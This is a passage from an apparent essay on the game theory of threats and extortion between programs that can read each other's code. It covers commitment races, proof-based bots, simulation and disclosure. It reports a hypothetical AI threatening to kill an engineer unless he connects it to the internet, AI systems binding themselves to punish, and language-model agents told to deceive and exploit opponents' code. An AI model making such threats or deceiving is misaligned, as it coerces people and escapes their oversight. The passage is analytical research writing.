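Alice could also write a program that reads Bob's code and distinguishes between the two kinds of refuser. It would leave Bob alone only if he refuses every threat, including unconditional ones:

```
REFUSER-SPARING THREAT PROGRAM
1. Run Bob's program against the unconditional threat program.
2. If it refuses to pay, stop.
3. Demand $1,000. If Bob refuses, press the button
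   with probability 0.2.
```

Alice's refuser-sparing program collects $1,000 from a target who always pays and leaves alone a target who never pays. It threatens Bob's third program because it finds that Bob's would pay if threatened unconditionally. But Bob's program refuses to pay because it finds that Alice's would not threaten a consistent refuser. Alice loses $100 on average and Bob loses $2,000.

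Never paying is now Bob's best response to the refuser-sparing program, so paying only unconditional threats no longer dominates never paying. Never paying is his best choice if Alice is more than half as likely to submit the refuser-sparing program as the unconditional one. However, Alice has little reason to submit the refuser-sparing program, because it never does better than the selective program and does worse against a target who pays only unconditional threats.

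A small change to Bob's third program reverses this. Before refusing, the program could check whether Alice's program would also threaten a copy of it that refuses her program but otherwise behaves as before. If so, Bob's program pays. It still refuses the selective program and pays the unconditional one, but now also pays the refuser-sparing program. If this revised version replaces the original among Bob's options, the refuser-sparing program weakly dominates Alice's other two. She should therefore submit it, and Bob's best reply is never to pay.

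The answer thus depends on which programs the players may submit. If they may submit any program, no program for Bob weakly dominates another, as long as neither gives away everything he owns. For any two of his programs, Alice could submit one that presses the button if Bob's text matches the first but not if it matches the second, or one that does the reverse. Restricting the players to programs that ignore wording, like those that Cooper and colleagues study, would rule out such arbitrary choices. The answer would still be unsettled, because all three of Alice's threat programs can work by observing how Bob's program behaves.

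### Commitment races

Each player does best if the other is the one who adapts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this can lead agents to commit as early as possible, before they understand what they are committing to. The warning is about agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created their present options. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake.

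Which agent is first in this race depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Alice could write her program a year after Bob and still be first if she had never considered what his would do and he had correctly predicted hers.

Two agents can also commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different standard formula. When they meet many years later, they can't avoid a war. Something similar would happen if Alice's program treated any payment below $4,750 as an insult and Bob's treated any demand as extortion.

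Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not think long enough to foresee this and make better commitments, because others may commit in the meantime. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing early.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo thinks the comparison may not hold. People find it hard to bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't commit to it. An AI system could bind itself permanently by changing its code, and others could more easily believe the commitment. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may care little about their reputation. Even so, Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment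 races are a serious problem.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, identifies a mistake that leads to the same kind of crash. In Chicken, a driver may reason that the opponent will correctly predict whatever the driver decides, so going straight will make the opponent swerve. If both drivers reason this way, they collide. In the button case, Alice would submit the unconditional program and Bob would submit the one that never pays, and both would get their worst result in the table.

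Gibbard illustrates the mistake with a sum. Someone good at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by giving the correct total. They can be confident that their total will be right, but they can't get $130 by writing "$130", because the total is $125 whatever they write. Likewise, Bob may be confident that Alice has predicted his program correctly, but if she has already submitted her program, he can't change it by choosing a different one for himself. Supporters of functional decision theory would disagree if Alice made her prediction by working through the same decision procedure as Bob.

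### Proof-based programs in Chicken

Programs that search for proofs cooperate well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't avoid this problem. *Modal Chicken*, a short technical post, examines two of them, CarefulBot and AstuteBot, along with two programs that always make the same move. One of these, NerveBot, always goes straight. CarefulBot goes straight only if it can prove that its opponent will swerve. AstuteBot goes straight if it can prove that doing so would lead its opponent to discover this and swerve. It also has a stronger proof system, with extra axioms stating that the weaker systems are consistent.

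Two CarefulBots both swerve. If either could prove that the other would swerve, it would go straight, and since the programs are identical, the other would go straight too and the proof would be wrong. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof, and both programs take the safe option. Using the payoffs from the first Chicken table, these are the results that follow from the post's analysis:

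| | NerveBot | CarefulBot | AstuteBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| NerveBot | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| CarefulBot | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| AstuteBot | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

AstuteBot takes advantage of CarefulBot, but both of them swerve for NerveBot, which reads nothing. The only stable pairs contain exactly one NerveBot. Two AstuteBots do well together, but either player could then raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by submitting NerveBot. If both players do this, they crash. (The post's author warns that the proofs may contain mistakes.)

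Some games have no stable pair of proof-based programs. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that for any finite list of proof-based programs that don't randomize, some other program beats every program on the list. Choosing a program at random doesn't help, because the opponent can still find a program that wins almost every time. If the programs themselves can randomize, every game has an equilibrium, but the post leaves open whether an efficient one always exists.

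Gibbard makes the same point with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Both players jump and land on one foot. One tries to match the other's choice of foot, and the other tries to avoid a match. Suppose two robots play this game and can read each other's programs. If both could predict the other's choice in time, one would use its prediction to match and the other would use its own to avoid a match, and they can't both succeed. So at least one robot must fail to predict the other in time, even though it can read all of the other's code.

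### Does a commitment to threaten make sense?

Yudkowsky denies that sensible agents would race to commit first. He thinks early commitments help only against opponents who respond to them foolishly. Against graded concession, for example, someone who insists on $6 out of $10 does slightly worse than someone who asks for a fair share, no matter how early they commit. Similarly, in the button case, Alice can at best break even against a target who never pays, whatever threat program she uses.

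*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that opponents who can't adapt at all, such as a rock, have no bargaining power. Either they are stupid, or more intelligent beings created them after making a commitment, in which case the target is dealing with those beings. By this reasoning, Bob should respond to Alice, who chose the unconditional program hoping he would pay, rather than to the program itself. But refusing for this reason protects him only if Alice expected the refusal when she chose her program. The post accepts that committing before reading the other side's commitment resembles a game of Chicken.

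DiGiovanni objects that both sides can use Yudkowsky's argument. Bob refuses to let his program depend on Alice's, because he wants her to see that threats are useless and adapt. Alice can do the same, because she wants him to see that resisting her threats is useless and adapt. If Bob ignores her commitment so that she can't exploit him, she might ignore his for the same reason.

Alice's commitment to threaten may have been sensible when she made it, even if her target turns out to refuse. At p = 0.2, she risks $100 for a chance of $1,000. If she thinks that a quarter of the targets who would refuse a selective threat would pay an unconditional one, she can expect to make an average of $175 from each of these targets. To show that such threats never make sense, one would have to explain why Alice should be nearly certain that Bob will refuse.

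One possible explanation is that all sufficiently capable agents reason alike. Bob could then treat his decision to refuse as evidence that Alice has seen the same argument and decided not to threaten him. DiGiovanni doubts that the resemblance would be close enough. Two agents can accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently, attend to different evidence about each other or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain differently, for example if one agent's earlier opponents usually gave way and the other's usually resisted. Alice also has an incentive to make her reasoning independent of Bob's, if she can and is confident that he will give in.

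Greater intelligence doesn't clearly remove the problem. DiGiovanni notes that more capable agents should get better at reaching outcomes everyone wants, as the programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma do. But in a bargaining problem, the obstacle is another agent, who may also be getting more capable.

One reader asked why people should work on such questions if future AI systems will understand them better. DiGiovanni answered that systems may have to make important commitments before they have that understanding, and that skill at other tasks may not carry over to these questions. Human developers could also build in a bad bargaining policy that the systems can't later undo.

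### Why updatelessness does not end the race

An updateless agent has no obvious need to commit early, because it can wait until a threat arrives and then do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. This prevents commitments that are bad only because the agent made them before it had time to think, but two updateless agents can still clash. As DiGiovanni points out, each will avoid reacting to the other's demand if reacting would weaken its position. They are then back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves.

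Yudkowsky stresses that updateless agents can learn anything they like without being harmed by it, because they decide in advance how each fact may affect their actions. But that decision involves a trade-off. If Bob's answer depends on Alice's program, he can pay when refusing would be worse, but he also gives her a reason to submit a program that makes refusing worse. Ignoring her program removes that reason, but he suffers more if she has committed anyway.

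No policy is best against every opponent, so an updateless agent must rely on its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned about this opponent. Suppose Bob's prior is that most threateners spare consistent refusers, while Alice's is that a quarter of refusers will give in to an unconditional threat. Bob submits the program that never pays, and Alice submits the program that threatens unconditionally. Each choice is reasonable given that player's prior, but together they cost Alice $100 and Bob $2,000 on average.

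Bob can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would depend on what he had learned about Alice, so she could still influence it. If he decides without using what he has learned, he is relying on his prior again.

### What could favor one side

If both sides have the same incentive to commit, the outcome may depend on other differences between them. For example, cooperation among targets could favor refusal. Suppose Alice can threaten 100 people, each of whom has $10,000. If only Bob refuses, she still makes $98,900 on average from threatening everyone, so his refusal gives her no reason to stop. If 91 refuse, she loses money. The targets could therefore submit programs that refuse as long as enough of the other targets' programs do too.

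Such an agreement has to be in place before Alice commits. If all 100 targets refuse and she threatens them anyway, they lose an average total of $200,000, compared with $100,000 if they had all paid. The agreement also doesn't prevent everybody paying from being stable. Kalai and colleagues note that their theorem extends to larger groups, and any target who stopped paying alone would still face the button. Threateners can also cooperate, for example by sharing the cost of punishing refusers so that later targets take threats more seriously.

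Third parties may also discourage threats. People would probably pay to get back a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. If a court fined Alice $1,000 for every threat, she couldn't profit even from targets who always paid. The fine works only if someone is powerful enough to collect it, which is less likely if the threatener is an AI system that nobody can easily retaliate against.

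DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand and because evolution tends to favor agents who care about fairness. But AI systems could have very different values from ours, and some may think aggressive demands are worth the risk of conflict.

Alice loses less than Bob when both commit. If her unconditional program meets a target who never pays, she loses $100 more than if she had made no threat, and Bob loses $1,000 more than if he had paid. If punishment were certain, she would lose $500 and he would lose an extra $9,000. She can therefore tolerate a much higher chance of being wrong about him than he can of being wrong about her.

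## Who gains when code can be read

When both programs can read each other, Bob pays in some stable pairs of programs and keeps his money in others. When only one program can read the other, the outcome is much less uncertain, and the player whose code is readable has the advantage.

### One-sided reading

If neither program can read the other, Alice can still write a punishment into her code, but it can't affect Bob's answer because he can't see it. The punishment gains her nothing if he pays and costs her $100 on average if he refuses, so she may as well leave it out. Bob can work this out and refuse. Alice might still bluff about the punishment, but Bob couldn't check her code.

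If only Alice's program can read the other's code, Bob submits the refusal program and her selective program doesn't threaten him. An unconditional threat would be no more effective, because Bob's program couldn't tell it from a selective one.

If Bob's program can read Alice's but hers can't read his, Alice submits the unconditional threat program. Bob's program finds a real 20% chance of losing $10,000, so it pays. Committing to refuse wouldn't deter Alice, because she can't see the commitment. She could even demand almost $2,000, the expected loss.

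| Whose code is readable? | Alice's program | Bob's program | Alice's result | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | No punishment | Refuses | $0 | $0 |
| Only Bob's | Selective threat | Refuses | $0 | $0 |
| Only Alice's | Unconditional threat | Pays | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both players' | Depends on the stable pair | Depends on the stable pair | $0 or $1,000 | $0 or −$1,000 |

A player who can read an opponent's code will adapt to it, and the opponent can plan for that. Having readable code therefore works like moving first, but it helps only a player whose code commits them to something useful. If Bob's code gives in to threats, letting Alice read it only shows her that he is worth threatening.

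### The worse predictor's advantage

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes the same effect in terms of prediction. An advanced AI system might predict people perfectly while remaining opaque to them. The paper reports an argument that this would benefit the people, because the AI system could verify their commitments but they couldn't verify its.

The essay also gives an example in which this advantage may not be enough. An AI system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if it later takes over the world without his help. He can't see whether it would carry out the threat, and once in power it would no longer have a reason to. In principle he could commit to refusing, and the system would foresee that the threat was useless. But the essay suggests that most people would probably give in unless they had prepared beforehand, and the system may foresee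 that too.

A related puzzle, "agent simulates predictor", is a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always contains $1,000. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it knows what is in the closed box before choosing. Either way, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this from a short argument about how such agents behave, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. A simpler agent that always takes only the closed box gets $1 million. Bob makes the same mistake as the agent that simulates the predictor if he reads Alice's program and then does whatever is best against it, because Alice can foresee that without reading his code.

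### Theorems about simulation

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random draw, and makes the best reply. The other player doesn't find out whether it was simulated.

Simulation can help both players when the only problem is trust. In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, an investor can let a company's AI system manage $100,000. If the system is honest, the investor and the company each gain $25,000, but it could steal everything. Without simulation, the investor doesn't invest. If simulating the system costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the investor simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking, while the company cheats 7%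 of the time. On average, the investor gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. They prove that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of such games if it is cheap enough.

Games with threats are different. In the following game, the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
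| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator chooses down and gets 2. But if the simulator simulates the other player before choosing, the other player can choose right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Choosing right works like a threat, because both players would get nothing if the simulator stuck with down. When simulation is free and optional, this outcome becomes a second equilibrium. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate, it becomes the only equilibrium.

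A player whose simulation is subsidized will always simulate, which makes the simulated player the first mover. Kovařík and colleagues apply this result to Chicken and to a game with threats. In both, the subsidy eliminates the simulator's favorite equilibrium. It can still help the simulator if the players would otherwise have randomized and often crashed.

Readability is a weakness when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that only the simulator can gain in such games. In one example, the simulator wins by guessing the other player's number. The button case differs because both players lose if Alice presses the button, and this shared loss makes a visible commitment valuable.

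Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each of them, and the first would keep the profits behind a four-letter password. The second wouldn't try to guess it, because guessing risks jail. But if the second could simulate the first's choice of password, they could easily steal the money, so the business would never start.

All these results assume that the simulator makes the best reply to what the simulation shows. They cover cases where Bob reads Alice's threat and pays, or where Alice reads Bob's refusal and gives up, but not cases where Alice reads his refusal and threatens him anyway because she has committed to doing so. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops another assumption, that the simulator can predict random draws. Simulation still increases cooperation in some games of trust,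 but determining whether it helps in a given game is computationally intractable in general.

Experiments with learning programs also show that adapting can be a disadvantage. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) trained pairs of programs to play Chicken. When neither program took account of the other's learning, small differences in their starting points decided which one learned to swerve. A program that took account of its opponent's learning could steer the opponent toward the equilibrium it preferred. For example, it can move toward going straight unconditionally, so that the opponent learns to swerve.

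### Publishing, hiding and refusing to look

If each player can choose whether to publish their code, a target who has committed to refusing should publish, because the selective program will then leave them alone. A target who would pay might prefer to hide their code, but once the refusers publish, Alice can infer that everyone still hiding would pay. Even before then, if half of all targets refuse and she can't tell them apart, she makes an average of $450 per target by threatening them all.

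Economists call this process unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarizes research showing that, under a range of conditions, the option of verifiable disclosure makes players act as if they had disclosed everything. Unraveling can fail if disclosure is expensive or if some players cannot disclose.

Alice has similar incentives. She should publish an unconditional threat program, since Bob will pay only if he believes the threat. She would rather hide a selective one, because Bob could read it and see that refusing is safe. If Bob knows this, he should suspect that a hidden program is selective or contains no punishment.

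Each player should therefore fix any problems with their commitment before publishing it. Critch and colleagues give similar advice to institutions, based on a surprising result about programs that search for proofs. If a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, because by Löb's theorem each finds a proof that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that before institutions with a similar policy reveal their inner workings, they should switch to defecting unless they can confirm that the other side will cooperate.

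Demanding confirmation also favors opponents whose code is easy to analyze. If Alice threatens anyone whose code she can't analyze, Bob should keep his refusal program short and clear.

The players could also refuse to look at each other's code. If both publish and only Alice looks, she sees that Bob won't pay and leaves him alone. If only Bob looks, Alice threatens him and he pays. Deciding whether to look is therefore another game of Chicken. Each player wants to be the one who doesn't look, but if neither looks, Alice may threaten Bob when he won't pay, which is the worst result for both.

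### Revealing only part of a program

A player who publishes selectively can mislead without lying. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a cautious player who judges each option by its worst possible result. The other player can truthfully reveal some of their own future moves.

In a simple example, the cautious player goes left or right, then the other player picks the final outcome. Going left gives the cautious player 0 or 2, and going right gives 1 or 3. The cautious player goes right because it guarantees at least 1, and ends up with 3 while the other player gets 2. But suppose the other player first reveals that, on the left, they would pick the outcome that gives the cautious player 2. Going left now guarantees 2, so the cautious player goes left and gets 2 instead of 3, while the other player gets 3 instead of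 2.

Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if each player makes n choices between two options, n disclosures are enough to produce any outcome that this method can reach. With ten choices each, the game has more than a million possible endings, but ten disclosures are still enough.

If Bob assumes the worst about code he can't read, Alice would need to disclose only one line of her program. Bob knows about her button, so at first he can't rule out losing everything even if he pays. She then reveals the line that leaves payers alone and keeps the rest secret. Bob is now sure of $9,000 if he pays but could still lose everything if he refuses, so he pays, even though the secret part might contain no punishment. When he can't read the whole program, he would do better to estimate the chance of punishment than to assume the worst.

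Full disclosure also has a drawback, because code can contain private information. Bob's program might reveal how much money he has, which would help Alice choose her demand. Alice's program might reveal how much she would really lose by pressing the button, which would help Bob choose how often to concede. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with two countries on the brink of war. One is secretly strong and could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm it. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defenses, so it refuses the inspection and the countries fight.

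DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses information only to programs that meet its conditions. The strong country could admit inspectors only if the other country's program commits it not to attack the weak point. They prove a folk theorem for these programs: players can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could get if the others punished them as harshly as possible without revealing the punishers' private information. As in ordinary program games, this includes outcomes in which Bob pays.

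Conditional disclosure still requires the players to inspect each other's programs without seeing the secrets. They could keep private data in a separate module, or put copies of their programs in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

### Partial transparency

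In practice, players may have only partial information about each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a library of eight programs. Each program is told how likely it is to be facing each of the eight. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it is willing to cooperate with is high enough. The researchers call this threshold the program's caution. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the information removes.

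The researchers tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 when the information was about how programs behaved and 0.07 when it was about the text of their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

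These figures assume that programs can't find certain proofs within their length limit, which depends on an open question in logic. If they can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there isn't a single threshold.

The result doesn't apply to threats. Conditional cooperation benefits both players, but in the button case transparency can make either a threat or a refusal credible, and those commitments conflict.

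Alice's threat also needs less credibility than Bob's refusal. At p = 0.2, the break-even points calculated earlier imply that Bob pays if he is more than 50% sure of Alice's threat, but she gives up an unconditional threat only if she is more than 90.9% sure that he will refuse. Suppose the players can never be more than 70% sure of each other's commitments. Alice can then make a convincing threat, but Bob can't convince her that he will refuse. Partial transparency therefore favors the threatener here, even if each player can read the other equally well.

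Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem that does apply to threats. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and neither randomizes in choosing a program, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. For instance, if Alice could secretly remove the punishment, publishing the rest of her program would not make her threat credible. Tests have the same weakness. Alice might send Bob's program sample demands to see whether it refuses, but the program could detect the tests and behave differently when the demand is real.

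### Programs written by language models

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models write programs that threaten each other or resist threats. The closest evidence comes from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gains one point for each coin they collect, of any color, and loses two points each time the opponent takes a coin of their color.

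The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds and could read the opponent's previous version each time. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Another language model then classified what each program was designed to do.

The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' code, and only they often wrote code meant to mislead. Even so, they didn't score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly added defenses and lost only a moderate amount to the others. In simulations of which types would spread, the plain score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative or only deceptive agents could persist.

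These exploitation attempts were not threats in the sense used here. The classification covered programs that exploited a flaw, but had no category for programs that back a demand with a punishment that also hurts the punisher. The results do suggest that models can find weaknesses in code and defend against them, which both Alice and Bob would need to do.

The agents' programs also read their opponents' code most often in the first round and much less often after that, although the agents kept revising their programs in response to their opponents. A published commitment has little effect on a program that doesn't read it. Randomized threats may be especially hard to communicate, because the models in a separate test were less accurate at predicting programs that used chance.

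### Many targets and many threateners

With more players, a record of past behavior can partly replace readable code. Later threateners may leave Bob alone if he has refused before, and later targets may believe Alice if she has carried out threats before. Pressing the button costs her $500, which is worthwhile if it persuades even one later target to pay $1,000 instead of refusing. But a ruthless reputation also puts off people who might have traded with her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively predicts that reputation will hurt threateners more often than it helps them.

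Open code gives Bob a reputation for refusing threats before he has refused any. It also lets every threatener who can read the code see which targets would give in.

Targets can make threats less profitable by punishing them together. Suppose ten people can each destroy $200 of Alice's money at a cost of $100 to themselves. If they all do so whenever she presses her button, they deter her as much as Bob's own retaliation button would, but each pays only a tenth of what he would. If they punish every demand, whether or not she presses the button, each demand costs her at least $2,000, and she loses money even on targets who pay.

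Each member of the group would rather leave the punishing to the others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Open code can help, because each target's program could join in the punishment only if the other targets' programs would do the same. Transparency among the targets is therefore more clearly useful to them than transparency between a target and a threatener. But people who are confident they will only ever make threats have no reason to join the group.

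Dividing the victim's money among several people can also make a threat less likely to succeed. Suppose Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. She demands $100 from each and presses the button with probability 0.2 unless all ten pay. Paying helps a person only if the other nine also pay, so it is worth paying only if the chance that all nine will is above 50%. If they decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be more than 92.6% likely to do so. But if Alice can threaten each person separately, dividing the money doesn't protect them, and they may find it harder to organize retaliation. The essay suggests that ransomware may work this way.

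Several threateners might also target the same person. Suppose many people have buttons like Alice's and each demands $1,000 from Bob with p = 0.2. He has reason to pay at most five of them, because he then has $5,000 left, and a 20% chance of losing that costs him no more on average than paying a sixth. The other threateners get nothing, and some may press their buttons. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes this as a threat auction that probably wouldn't work well for the threateners, since someone who expects many demands has more reason to commit to refusing them all.
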